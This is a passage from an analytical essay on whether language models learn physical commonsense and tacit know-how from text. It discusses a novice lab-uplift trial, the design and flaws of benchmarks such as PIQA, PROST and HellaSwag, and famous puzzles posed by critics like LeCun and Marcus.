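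The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with predictions from subject experts and experienced forecasters.

| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
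| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures represent five people and four people, too few to show which group was better. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

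Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because novices traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the people with no mentor and no language model taught themselves to do it, using the internet and practice. This may be the most revealing result for tacit knowledge, because it shows that, at least for this task, public writing and video contain a good part of what laboratories pass on in person.

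Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, partly because they had to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often suggested wrong ones. These mistakes involved symbols and facts, which a text-trained system should handle well, rather than dexterity. A low completion rate in a laboratory therefore does not necessarily show that the missing knowledge was tacit.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text. These ratings are the trial's best support for critics of text, but they reflect participants' opinions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to video or text.

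### What the model knows and what the reader can do

Someone using a language model to help with an experiment may not ask the right question, may not notice a wrong answer, or may understand a good answer but lack the manual skill to carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) helps to separate these problems because it describes tests that novices took entirely on computers. Novices with access to language models beat those without on seven of eight sets of tests, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better still when they worked alone, so some of their knowledge was lost even though the tests required no manual skill.

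The laboratory trial also shows signs of this loss. In the group with access to models, 40% of people never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, this group came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a sharper question, but novices may not know enough to do either. Pavese's comparison with a program also applies here, since an answer may contain steps that an expert can carry out but a beginner can't.

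The trial therefore does not directly measure how much laboratory know-how the models had. Even a high completion rate would not have shown this, because the participants supplied the eyesight, manual work and practice. The trial also does not isolate the contribution of text, since the models could interpret images too. The models date from mid-2025, so the estimate of how much they helped is now out of date.

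### What people have written down since

When Polanyi wrote, a beginner's main written sources were textbooks and manuals, whose authors had to guess what readers would find difficult. On a forum, a beginner describes what went wrong and someone who knows the craft answers. The question shows the expert a gap they had overlooked, so forums are well suited to capturing what Collins calls relational knowledge. Collins says that people can make such knowledge explicit at least a bit at a time, and an archive of questions and answers does this on a large scale. The internet-only group in the trial could read such forums but not post to them, which is roughly a language model's position in pretraining.

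Transcripts of instructional videos add a great deal of text that developers can train models on, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody seems to have measured how much practical skill these transcripts capture.

Written text certainly leaves out some know-how. Stanley argues that people can always put know-how into words, and gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his style and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has expressed what he knows, but only to someone watching, because a reader of the transcript can't see what "this" refers to. The same happens when a baker says the dough should feel "like that" or a mechanic says to stop tightening "about there." A captioner could describe the movement, and people supply such details when a developer asks for them, as in the experiment with picture captions. But a description of dough as "soft and slightly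 tacky" still relies on the reader having touched something tacky.

An engineer could replace the boxer's "this" with measurements. Sensors that record a bicycle's lean, steering and speed 100 times a second would produce about a million numbers in an hour's ride. Printed out, the numbers would be a sort of text, but they are really robot data in written form, and people rarely publish such records in ordinary prose. The numbers would also depend on the rider's weight and the shape of the frame, so a learner with a different bicycle would still have to practise.

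## What physical commonsense tests measure

Most evidence about what language models know of the physical world comes from written multiple-choice tests, which are much cheaper to run than the laboratory trial, where novices did the work by hand. These tests cover physical commonsense, meaning everyday knowledge of how objects and materials behave. A model's score depends partly on that knowledge, but also on how people wrote the questions and whether the answers have since got into the training data.

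### Household tips with one wrong version

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used tests. Each item gives a household goal and two solutions, and the model has to choose the one that works. For example, if the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, one solution is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a trash bag.

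Online workers wrote the items. When they could choose any task and tool, they mostly named forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely the hundreds of other things in their homes. To counter this reporting bias, the researchers gave each worker a link to a project on Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself instructions, as inspiration. The worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a wrong solution that sounds right. In about 60% of items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Other workers checked the items, and the researchers dropped those on which people disagreed.

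The researchers then filtered out items that a program could answer from superficial cues. They trained BERT on 5,000 items and used it to turn each of the other items into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and discarded the items whose right answers the classifiers predicted too easily, because the wording of those items probably gave the answer away. About 21,000 items were left.

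On PIQA, people scored 94.9%, by majority vote among workers who had passed a qualifying round. The best model of 2019, RoBERTa, scored 77.1% after training on PIQA's training items, and guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the solutions differed by the word "spoon", but close to chance when they differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". Bisk and colleagues took the gap between people and RoBERTa as support for their view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting.

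A program could choose the bag over the tin can as a pillow without anything like a mental picture of either. People write about blowing into bags and tying them up much more often than they write about doing either to a tin can, so the solution with the bag is the more likely string of words. Comparing the two strings this way doesn't involve softness, which is what makes the bag a better pillow. Other test items are harder to answer this way. To push out a strawberry's stem with a straw, you start from the bottom, and the wrong solution differs only in starting from the top. RoBERTa got this item wrong, but a model trained on text that included the tip could answer from memory.

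### A test built from templates

Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021), in *PROST*, tried to block both shortcuts. They wrote 14 sentence templates by hand and filled them with ordinary objects, which produced 18,736 questions on ten concepts such as mass, rolling, breaking and bouncing. The test has no training items, so a model can't learn the question writers' habits from them. In one template, someone drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to pick the one most likely to break. Another resembles LeCun's cup because it also depends on friction. In it, someone slides bricks across four surfaces, covered with materials such as ice, carpet, gravel and grass.

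Two further controls test whether a model uses the meaning of the question. The objects appear in every possible order, and each question also has a reversed version, such as which object is *least* likely to break.

The researchers tested 17 text-only models. The best of those that could attempt all ten concepts scored 31.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On the sliding bricks, the models averaged 19.9%. The controls showed that the models were responding to the order of the options and the phrasing of the question instead of reasoning. Models were right 40% of the time when the correct object came last in the list and 9% when it came third. Reversing the question changed a model's accuracy by an average of 17.6 percentage points, though anyone who knows that glass breaks more easily than a pillow can answer both versions.

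Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that more text and larger models were unlikely to help much, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. A version of the T5 model with about 3 billion weights scored 33.3% over nine concepts. After another group trained such a model on reading comprehension and school science questions, it scored 46.7%, and its score on breaking rose from 34% to 81%. This extra training used only text, which either supplied missing facts or taught the model to answer questions with some it already had. GPT-3 is also about sixty times larger than the largest model in the study, and tests of larger models contradicted Paik and Aroca-Ouellette's similar conclusion about the colours of objects.

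PROST's 2,400 questions about breaking all use the same ten objects, so a single error about plates could lead a model to answer hundreds of them incorrectly. The number of questions makes the test look more precise than it is.

The two tests also have little in common. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained a model further on PIQA, its PROST score fell. If PIQA's thousands of household tips had taught the model general physics, the score should have risen. The researchers suspect that the model mostly learned PIQA's format, style and vocabulary.

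A stricter control, which neither test uses throughout, is to write two situations that have the same two possible outcomes but different correct answers. Suppose someone jerks a table with a cup on it, and the cup stands on a rubber mat in one version and on an oily tabletop in the other. The model has to predict whether the cup moves with the table or gets left behind. A model that ignores the surface will give the same answer both times and get exactly one right, so it will score zero if the tester gives credit only for getting both right. Han and colleagues built their physical problems this way.

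### Which tests have stopped separating models

Commonsense tests tend to become too easy for models quickly. On SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing what happens next in a story, people scored 88% and the models of the time less than 60%. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced a harder replacement, reports that BERT soon scored over 86%. The new test was designed so that people would score about 95% and models less than 50%, but by 2021 a model called UNICORN had scored 93.9%. Both tests are now of little use for comparing good models.

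PIQA has limited room left to distinguish stronger models, although developers still reported scores on it for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, about five years after PIQA's release. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights on PIQA. It scored 86.4%, only 8.5 points below the human score.

*Global PIQA* (2025) describes a successor to PIQA that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand in over 100 languages. For the first of its two parts, native speakers wrote 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of the items involve local foods, customs or other culture-specific things. The second part has 103 less culture-specific questions, translated into 131 varieties and partly inspired by PIQA, PROST and a newer test called EWoK. Some commercial models average over 90% across languages, so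 average scores no longer distinguish the best models well.

On the translated questions, even the best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. The physical facts are the same in every language, so a model that answers correctly in English and fails in a language with little written text presumably has the fact but can't read the question well enough to use it. A low score on a written test can therefore reflect poor reading instead of missing physical knowledge, and this may be true of some of PROST's results from 2021.

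### Right answers without the question

Chizhov and colleagues measured how much models rely on cues in the answer options by removing the question and having the model choose from the options alone. If a test measures whether a model can connect a goal with a method, the model's score should then fall to the level of guessing. The table gives the results for the same Gemma 3 model. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained without the question.

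| Test | Guessing | With the question | Without the question | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 73% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 74% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 86% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | None |

Only Winogrande, whose options are single words, passed this check. Stronger models also show the effect. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion weights, scored about 92% on HellaSwag with the question and 70% without it. Across all the models Chizhov and colleagues tried on HellaSwag, about 68% of choices, right or wrong, stayed the same when the question was removed.

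For PIQA, however, these figures overstate the problem. It takes some physical knowledge to see that blowing into a tin can and tying it up is odd, whatever the goal. It also takes some to see that beef and lettuce go *into* a hard taco shell, not *onto* it. A model that picks the sensible method without knowing the goal may be using the knowledge that PIQA was meant to test, so the last column is best read as an upper limit on what superficial cues could explain.

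Some of the cues have nothing to do with physics. Chizhov and colleagues used a language model to check grammar, and it found problems in 34% of PIQA's wrong solutions but only 13% of its right ones. A model could therefore score somewhat better just by choosing the more grammatical solution. The 2019 filter could not have caught every cue, because it removed those detectable in BERT's representations of the text, and later models can detect patterns that BERT missed.

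Chizhov and colleagues also replaced the right solution with "none of the above", so that the only alternative was a method that doesn't work. On PIQA questions that Gemma had previously answered correctly, it chose the new option only 8% of the time. It could usually tell which of two methods was better, but it seldom rejected the bad one when nothing better was available. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that some of the "wrong" solutions may be acceptable. Models may also tend to avoid the phrase "none of the above". Still, a high score on a two-way choice is poor evidence that a chatbot can tell someone whether a particular method will work.

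### Questions with faults

HellaSwag's faults come from the way its designers made it. They took the beginnings of passages from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They used the real endings as the right answers and had the first GPT model write the wrong ones. That model wrote badly, and one of its endings recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats.

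To estimate how common such problems are, Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to examine all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. The model found wildly implausible wrong answers in 85% of the questions and grammar or spelling mistakes in 31% of the prompts. It found more than one right option in 8% of the questions, and an official answer that was not the best one in 1.1%.

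These faults push scores in both directions. A small Llama model averaged 62%, but it scored 65% where the wrong options contained language errors, which make them easier to rule out, and 54% where the right answer contained them. Ambiguous questions also limit how high a model can score through common sense alone. A perfect reasoner guessing between equally good endings would lose about 4 points, and it would lose about one more to wrong official answers. A model that scored 99% would have to be using something besides common sense, such as prior exposure to the answers or cues to which ending a person wrote.

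People also do not reliably agree with official answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that participants chose the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average across nine benchmarks. It recommends using people's own responses as the standard when measuring whether a machine is *humanlike*. That makes sense for questions about a person's feelings or intentions, where there may be no single right answer. It would work less well for physical facts, which most people can get wrong. For example, most sighted participants in the study of animal appearance were wrong about whether sharks have scales.

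Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag still gives some useful signal, because the intended answer is nearly always the best option. A developer can use it to notice that a training run has gone wrong. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a model understands physical events, such as what happens when someone washes a dog.

### Memorised answers

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. PIQA is at risk because it has been public since 2019 and because the Instructables projects that inspired its questions are ordinary web pages, which any large collection of web text may include. Bisk and colleagues had to search the web to check some answers, and they noted that a model trained on enough web pages might well outperform people. They added that matching people by training heavily on similar material was not the goal.

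Memorising PIQA's answers teaches a model nothing about the objects in the questions, but a model that read on a do-it-yourself site that a hair net over a vacuum cleaner's nozzle will catch a lost earring has learned a physical fact from text, as a person might. That model has enough knowledge in the least demanding sense, because it can answer questions about familiar situations. Its score doesn't show whether it could predict what would happen with a stocking or a paper towel in place of the net.

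Chizhov and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained why models could choose the same HellaSwag answers without seeing the questions. Memorising the answers would explain why a model kept its correct choices but not its wrong ones, and many of the unchanged choices were wrong. The models were also no more likely to keep their choice on questions that closely resembled HellaSwag's training items. This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the models' use of cues, although the researchers can't rule it out for models whose training data is secret. These tests don't measure how many points contamination adds to an ordinary HellaSwag score.

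The more reliable remedy is to keep the questions private, which is possible for a test but not for puzzles that critics have made famous. Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, did this with SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. In 2024 he said the leading models scored less than 50%, and OpenAI's o1-preview got 41.7%. A copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard from November 2025 has Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. A year later, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gave 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, compared with 83.7% for people. If the answers stayed private, models can't have nearly doubled their score by memorising them.

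The remaining gap between Fable and people is too small to mean much. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the human figure comes from nine participants, who answered only some of the questions. If one of them had scored 16 points lower, the human average would have matched Fable's score. Physical situations also make up only part of the test, and a model can lose marks by falling for trick wording that has nothing to do with how objects behave.

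### Getting it right every time

The models tested on PROST failed when the researchers merely reordered or reversed a question. The best models of 2026 are far more consistent, and measuring their remaining inconsistency takes a test designed to detect it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text and some with pictures. The researchers wrote new questions and kept only the 136 that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote three variations on each.

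On a single try, the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter score separates these models more clearly. It gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On this score, the five leaders averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

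The leading models' scores fell from about 97% on single questions to 86% on whole families, a smaller drop than random errors would have caused. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families entirely right. The leaders' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families. Even so, each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time. This pattern suggests abilities that are unreliable on certain kinds of question, more than random error across all questions or a complete lack of knowledge.

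People aren't perfectly consistent either. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the leading models' single-attempt scores. Few of them would probably give 16 right answers in a row for every family. But a person who miscounts blocks will usually notice on a second look, and a robot or an automated warehouse has to be right nearly every time.

### Knowing and seeing

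Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects another 23%. In one public question, which several models failed, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The models can presumably explain why hot coffee steams, since many books explain it, but that doesn't help if they can't see which mugs are steaming.

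Kelly and colleagues also found that extra time to reason helped models much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture at the start, further reasoning mostly works from the wrong information, whereas a question in words already contains everything the model needs.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test published that month, supports the finding about sight. Its makers checked that people find its 2,876 visual questions easy, but representative multimodal models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

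These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute about text. The strongest models make most of their elementary mistakes in perception, where critics of text expect trouble. But these models have trained on enormous numbers of images, so a lack of pictures can't be the explanation. The results fit LeCun's older complaint, that text contains too little information, less well than his more recent one, that current methods don't learn well from visual data. A mistake in perception also doesn't necessarily show a lack of physical knowledge, since a person born blind would fail the question about the mugs but could still understand steam.

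The 73% figure depends on the mix of questions, since a test with more pictures will produce more visual errors. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the test overrepresents whatever models found hard in mid-2026. Only 16 of the 544 questions test commonsense and physical reasoning, which covers gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist. Good overall scores and visual errors are therefore both weak evidence about whether models have mastered everyday physics.

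### Questions that nobody can write down

Trott argues in *Language models and the ineffable* that if some knowledge can't be put into words, a text-only model's perfect score would be no evidence that it has that knowledge, even on a test with no faulty items, cues or leaks. A tester can give such a model only words and get only words back, so the test can cover only knowledge that can be put into words.

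If a task can be expressed in words, it may be possible for a model to learn it from words. Trott expected that readers would need experience of rocks and vases to know what "it" refers to in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Yet some models trained only on text respond to sentences like this much as people do. The models may use a shortcut where people imagine the collision, but no score on that sentence could show whether they do. Even a model that looked up every correct answer in an enormous table could not be identified from its answers alone.

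Trott still recommends altering the questions to see whether the model's performance holds up. That limits what a table of stored answers could do in practice, because nobody can store answers to every arrangement of pulleys or every leaning stack of boxes. Trott's conclusion also concerns only what a model *could* learn from language. Text-only models can still fail tests in words because hardly anybody has written down the relevant facts, even if somebody could, as with the position and order of things in captions. Such failures are informative, but successes support only limited conclusions.

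How much these tests miss depends on how much knowledge can't be put into words, which seems to vary by subject and language. Most people recognise hundreds of faces but can't describe one well enough for a stranger to pick it out. English speakers name smells much less consistently than things they see, but speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, name both equally well, so smells can be put into words. Pain is harder to describe, although doctors have had some success with a questionnaire that offers patients words such as "throbbing" and "burning", because certain groups of words help indicate the cause.

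Physical commonsense is relatively easy to test in writing because its results are usually easy to state. A waiter may be unable to describe how a tray feels when it is about to tip, but he can say that the glasses will slide to the left. A written test can check that prediction even if he makes it by feel, but it can't provide the feeling as input. A person handed two sealed cartons of milk can say at once which is fuller. To ask a text-only model the same question, a tester would have to weigh the cartons and write down the numbers, which would turn it into a question about arithmetic.

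## How later models did on the examples critics chose

Critics of language models often argue from a single everyday question, and defenders reply by putting the same question to a newer model. The table lists the best-known questions about the physical world. For each one, a later model has given the correct answer, although nobody seems to have recorded when a model first did so for LeCun's question about an object on a table.

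| Question | First posed | What went wrong | First right answer on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if you drink cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it? | August 2020 | GPT-3 had the drinker die | A newer GPT-3, 2022 |
| How do you get a dining table through a doorway narrower than the table? | August 2020 | GPT-3 sawed the door in half | GPT-3 itself on another setting, August 2020 |
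| What goes wrong if you stir lemonade with a cigarette? | August 2020 | GPT-3 wandered off into cremation | GPT-3 itself on another setting, August 2020 |
| What happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table? | January 2022 | LeCun predicted failure but reported no test | None with a date and a transcript |
| Seven gears form a closed ring. If one turns clockwise, which way does another turn? | March 2023 | GPT-4 sometimes named a direction, though the ring can't turn | GPT-4 with a longer prompt, March 2023 |
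| How can you stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail? | March 2023 | ChatGPT gave a poor arrangement | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? | February 2026 | 42 of 53 models said to walk | The other 11 models, February 2026 |

### The cup on the pushed table

LeCun predicted on the podcast that models would fail his question, and he didn't describe trying it on any. Current chatbots answer that the object moves with the table, and people who expect scale to be enough often cite his remark as a failed prediction. But nobody appears to have published a test of the question that gives the exact wording, the models' names, the dates and repeated answers. So it's unclear which model first got it right, or whether that model had already trained on transcripts of his remark.

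LeCun has not changed his mind. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, he said that language models "don't really understand the physical world", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. In his April 2026 lecture, Brown University reported, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a very bad method and might be dangerous. On that view, answering one question about a cup correctly matters less than recognizing when a change in the situation changes the answer.

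The cup moves with the table only while the table's acceleration stays below *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of static friction between them and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The cup's mass, *m*, makes no difference, because friction can't exceed *μmg*, and dividing by *m* leaves *μg*. A full cup and an empty one therefore start to slip at the same acceleration. If *μ* is 0.4, this is 0.4 × 9.8, or about 3.9 metres per second squared. Someone who gets a table moving at half a metre per second in half a second accelerates it at only 1 metre per second squared, so LeCun's answer is right for ordinary pushing.

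It is wrong for the trick in which a performer whips a tablecloth out from under the crockery. Once the cloth slips, friction accelerates the cup forward at roughly *μg* until the cloth clears it. If the cup stands a distance *L* from the cloth's trailing edge and the cloth accelerates at *a*, this takes √(2*L*/(*a* − *μg*)) seconds. Suppose *L* is 30 centimetres and the coefficient of friction *μ* is 0.4 for both the cloth and the bare table. If the performer accelerates the cloth at 60 metres per second squared, it clears the cup in a tenth of a second. The cup travels about 2 centimetres on the cloth and another 2 on the table before it stops. At 6.3 metres per second squared, the cloth takes half a second to clear the cup, which travels about a metre in all and probably falls to the floor.

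A tall glass may tip over instead. It does so when the acceleration exceeds *g* times the radius of its base divided by the height of its centre of mass. A glass with a base 3 centimetres in radius and a centre of mass 10 centimetres up tips at 2.9 metres per second squared, before it would start to slide.

A model could get the tablecloth trick right from memory, because people have written about it so often, but it would be less likely to have read about a performer who pulls too slowly. A tester could therefore ask about a slow push, a sharp jerk, a tall glass and a slow-moving tablecloth, and see whether the answers change when they should. Nobody appears to have published such a test of language models.

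### What GPT-3 did with a dining table

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used questions that a model had failed. Their 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, gave the openings of short stories and GPT-3's continuations. In one, someone wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 wrote that they would have to remove the door, then had them cut the door in half with a table saw and take away the top half. Marcus and Davis pointed out that people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off, and that a table saw is built into a workbench, so it can't cut a standing door.

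Marcus and Davis released the full record of their 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They labelled 71 of them successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, and warned that these totals were essentially meaningless. They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled well.

The record is more useful for comparing GPT-3's answers at two settings. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague who had access ran the questions for them, nearly all at both settings. At the first setting, GPT-3 always produced the continuation it assigned the highest probability, and at the second it sometimes produced less probable words. By Marcus and Davis's labels, it succeeded on 12 of 22 physical questions at the first setting and 5 of 21 at the second.

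Each of the two famous physical failures came from only one of two settings. In the dining table example, GPT-3 wrote at the other setting that the reader would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. When asked about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 gave a published answer that turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. These answers show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it lacked the knowledge.

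The juice question, which Marcus and Davis classed as biology, is better evidence against GPT-3. When someone with a blocked nose drank cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of bleach, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in hospital. It did the same when the added liquid was suntan lotion or lubricant. When it was grape juice, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead." It failed the grape juice question at both settings, and again after Marcus and Davis corrected a missing word in the prompt. GPT-3 apparently reproduced the bad ending typical of such stories whether or not the added liquid was harmful.

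### Alexander and Marcus on what a fixed example means

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of these questions that the original had failed, and scored its answers at 4.5 out of 6. In those answers, the legs came off the dining table, cigarette ash made the lemonade bitter, and the drinker sipped the juice to see if the grape had spoiled the taste. Alexander took off half a mark for the answer about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because it suggested that the court might forgive him.

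Alexander saw a cycle in this. Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial and concludes that the task requires real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does the task, and critics move on to a slightly harder one. He therefore expected scale to remove the next set of errors too. But he acknowledged that fixing errors doesn't prove a model is intelligent, since someone could fix one silly habit after another in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, and ELIZA would still have no real intelligence.

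In his reply the next day, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given question right, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the models still had no internal model of how the world works, but had more text to match patterns against, so testers had to look a little harder for failures. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4.

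He also reported a more damaging result from Davis, who had rerun the whole set and found only modest gains overall, with the newer model failing some questions that the old one had got right. Alexander could not have seen this, since he tested only questions that the old model had failed. Testing that way makes a model appear to improve even if nothing has changed. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, a tester who retries the 50 or so it missed will see about 25 "improvements". Two of Alexander's four clear successes, the dining table and the lemonade, were on questions that the original GPT-3 had passed at its other setting. The juice answer is more convincing, because the original had failed that question every time.

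GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a forum post, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 questions Alexander had used, the six above and nine that Marcus had first put to GPT-2. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these questions. Another replied that copying should have reproduced the errors, because Marcus's articles contain only the bad continuations. But Marcus and Davis's record states the natural solutions to the dining-table problem, and Alexander had since posted a correct answer online. One reader tried a couple of reworded versions, and GPT-4 did just as well on them.

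According to the same discussion, Marcus responded that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so nobody could predict which problems GPT-4 would solve. He thought this made it hard to judge GPT-4's likely effects on society.

Marcus's proposed bet could not have settled the disagreement. He said that he and Davis might find fewer glaring errors per attempt with GPT-4, and Alexander would have predicted the same. Someone who looks for a day will find many failures in any imperfect system used by millions of people, so Marcus could have won the bet even if scale was steadily removing the errors.

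Only unpublished questions could provide evidence to distinguish the two views. A tester would write many versions of each problem, keep them private, and run each new generation of models on every version several times, including versions that earlier models passed. If Marcus is right, scores will rise on the famous wording but barely move on the private versions, whereas if Alexander is right, both will rise together. The top score on SimpleBench's private questions nearly doubled in two years, which supports Alexander, though that test is only partly about physical situations.

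Even a clear rise in scores would not confirm Alexander's claim, in the title of his post, that size was responsible. Between GPT-3 and the models of 2026, developers also added human feedback, images and reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of size, a tester would have to compare models that differ only in size.

### Seven gears and nine eggs

LeCun posed a harder puzzle in March 2023. Seven gears, numbered in order, sit on axles around a circle, and each meshes with the gears on either side. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn?

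Gears that mesh turn in opposite directions. Going from gear 3 up to gear 7 takes four steps, and an even number of reversals would make gear 7 turn clockwise, like gear 3. Going the other way, through gears 2 and 1, takes three steps and would make gear 7 turn anticlockwise. It can't do both, so no gear turns. Any closed ring with an odd number of gears locks in this way.

Users posted single exchanges with GPT-4 on social media, and its answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In one widely shared success, the prompt told GPT-4 to reason carefully, step by step, and added that the question came from LeCun, who doubted systems like it. Readers can't tell from one such answer whether GPT-4 succeeded because of the instruction, because the mention of LeCun hinted at a catch, or by chance.

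A good variant would use eight gears, so that the ring turns freely and gear 7 turns clockwise. Gear 7 also turns clockwise if seven gears stand in an open row. A model that only alternated directions along the row would get both of these right but miss LeCun's version. A model that had memorised "it locks" would get only LeCun's version right. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested gears and pulleys as a class in a set of 155 experiments, but on models that take images as well as text.

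The puzzle is also an odd choice for showing the limits of text. Introductions to gears state the only physical fact it requires, which is that meshed gears turn in opposite directions. The puzzle tests whether a model applies that rule all the way round the ring, which fits LeCun's later complaint about planning better than his original point about knowledge that nobody writes down.

The stacking problem came from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4 and were impressed by it. In 2023 they asked it how to arrange a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom and arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three. It laid the laptop across the eggs, stood the bottle on the laptop, and balanced the nail on the bottle's cap with its flat head down. ChatGPT gave a worse answer to the same request.

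GPT-4's plan spreads the load sensibly. If the laptop and bottle together weigh 3 kilograms, each of the nine eggs carries about a third of a kilogram, which a sound egg can bear. But the plan has nothing to stop the eggs from rolling on a smooth book, so a nudge could bring the whole pile down. The researchers judged the answer by reading it and didn't report building the stack.

This example is useful because the researchers invented the combination of objects so that it would be unlike anything on the web, and they said the version they tested was not multimodal. But they published only one answer from each model, with no variants.

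### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* soon reported a broader test for Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". On ten tries each, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, 71.5% chose driving.

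Some right answers were given for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On ten further tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right all ten times, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

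Later retests show uneven progress:

- In May 2026, Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, reported 51 runs through ordinary chat interfaces, using a car wash 100 feet away. He classed 21 as failures. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word with their reasoning mode off, and three of the four passed with it on. The exception, GPT-5.4, replied that driving 100 feet to a car wash because the car is dirty "is how a joke starts".
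- DeepSeek R1 had worked out the right answer in April, decided that the question was a riddle, and switched to walking. In May, it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.
- Mistral's newer model did worse than the one it replaced.
- Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, recorded 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving.
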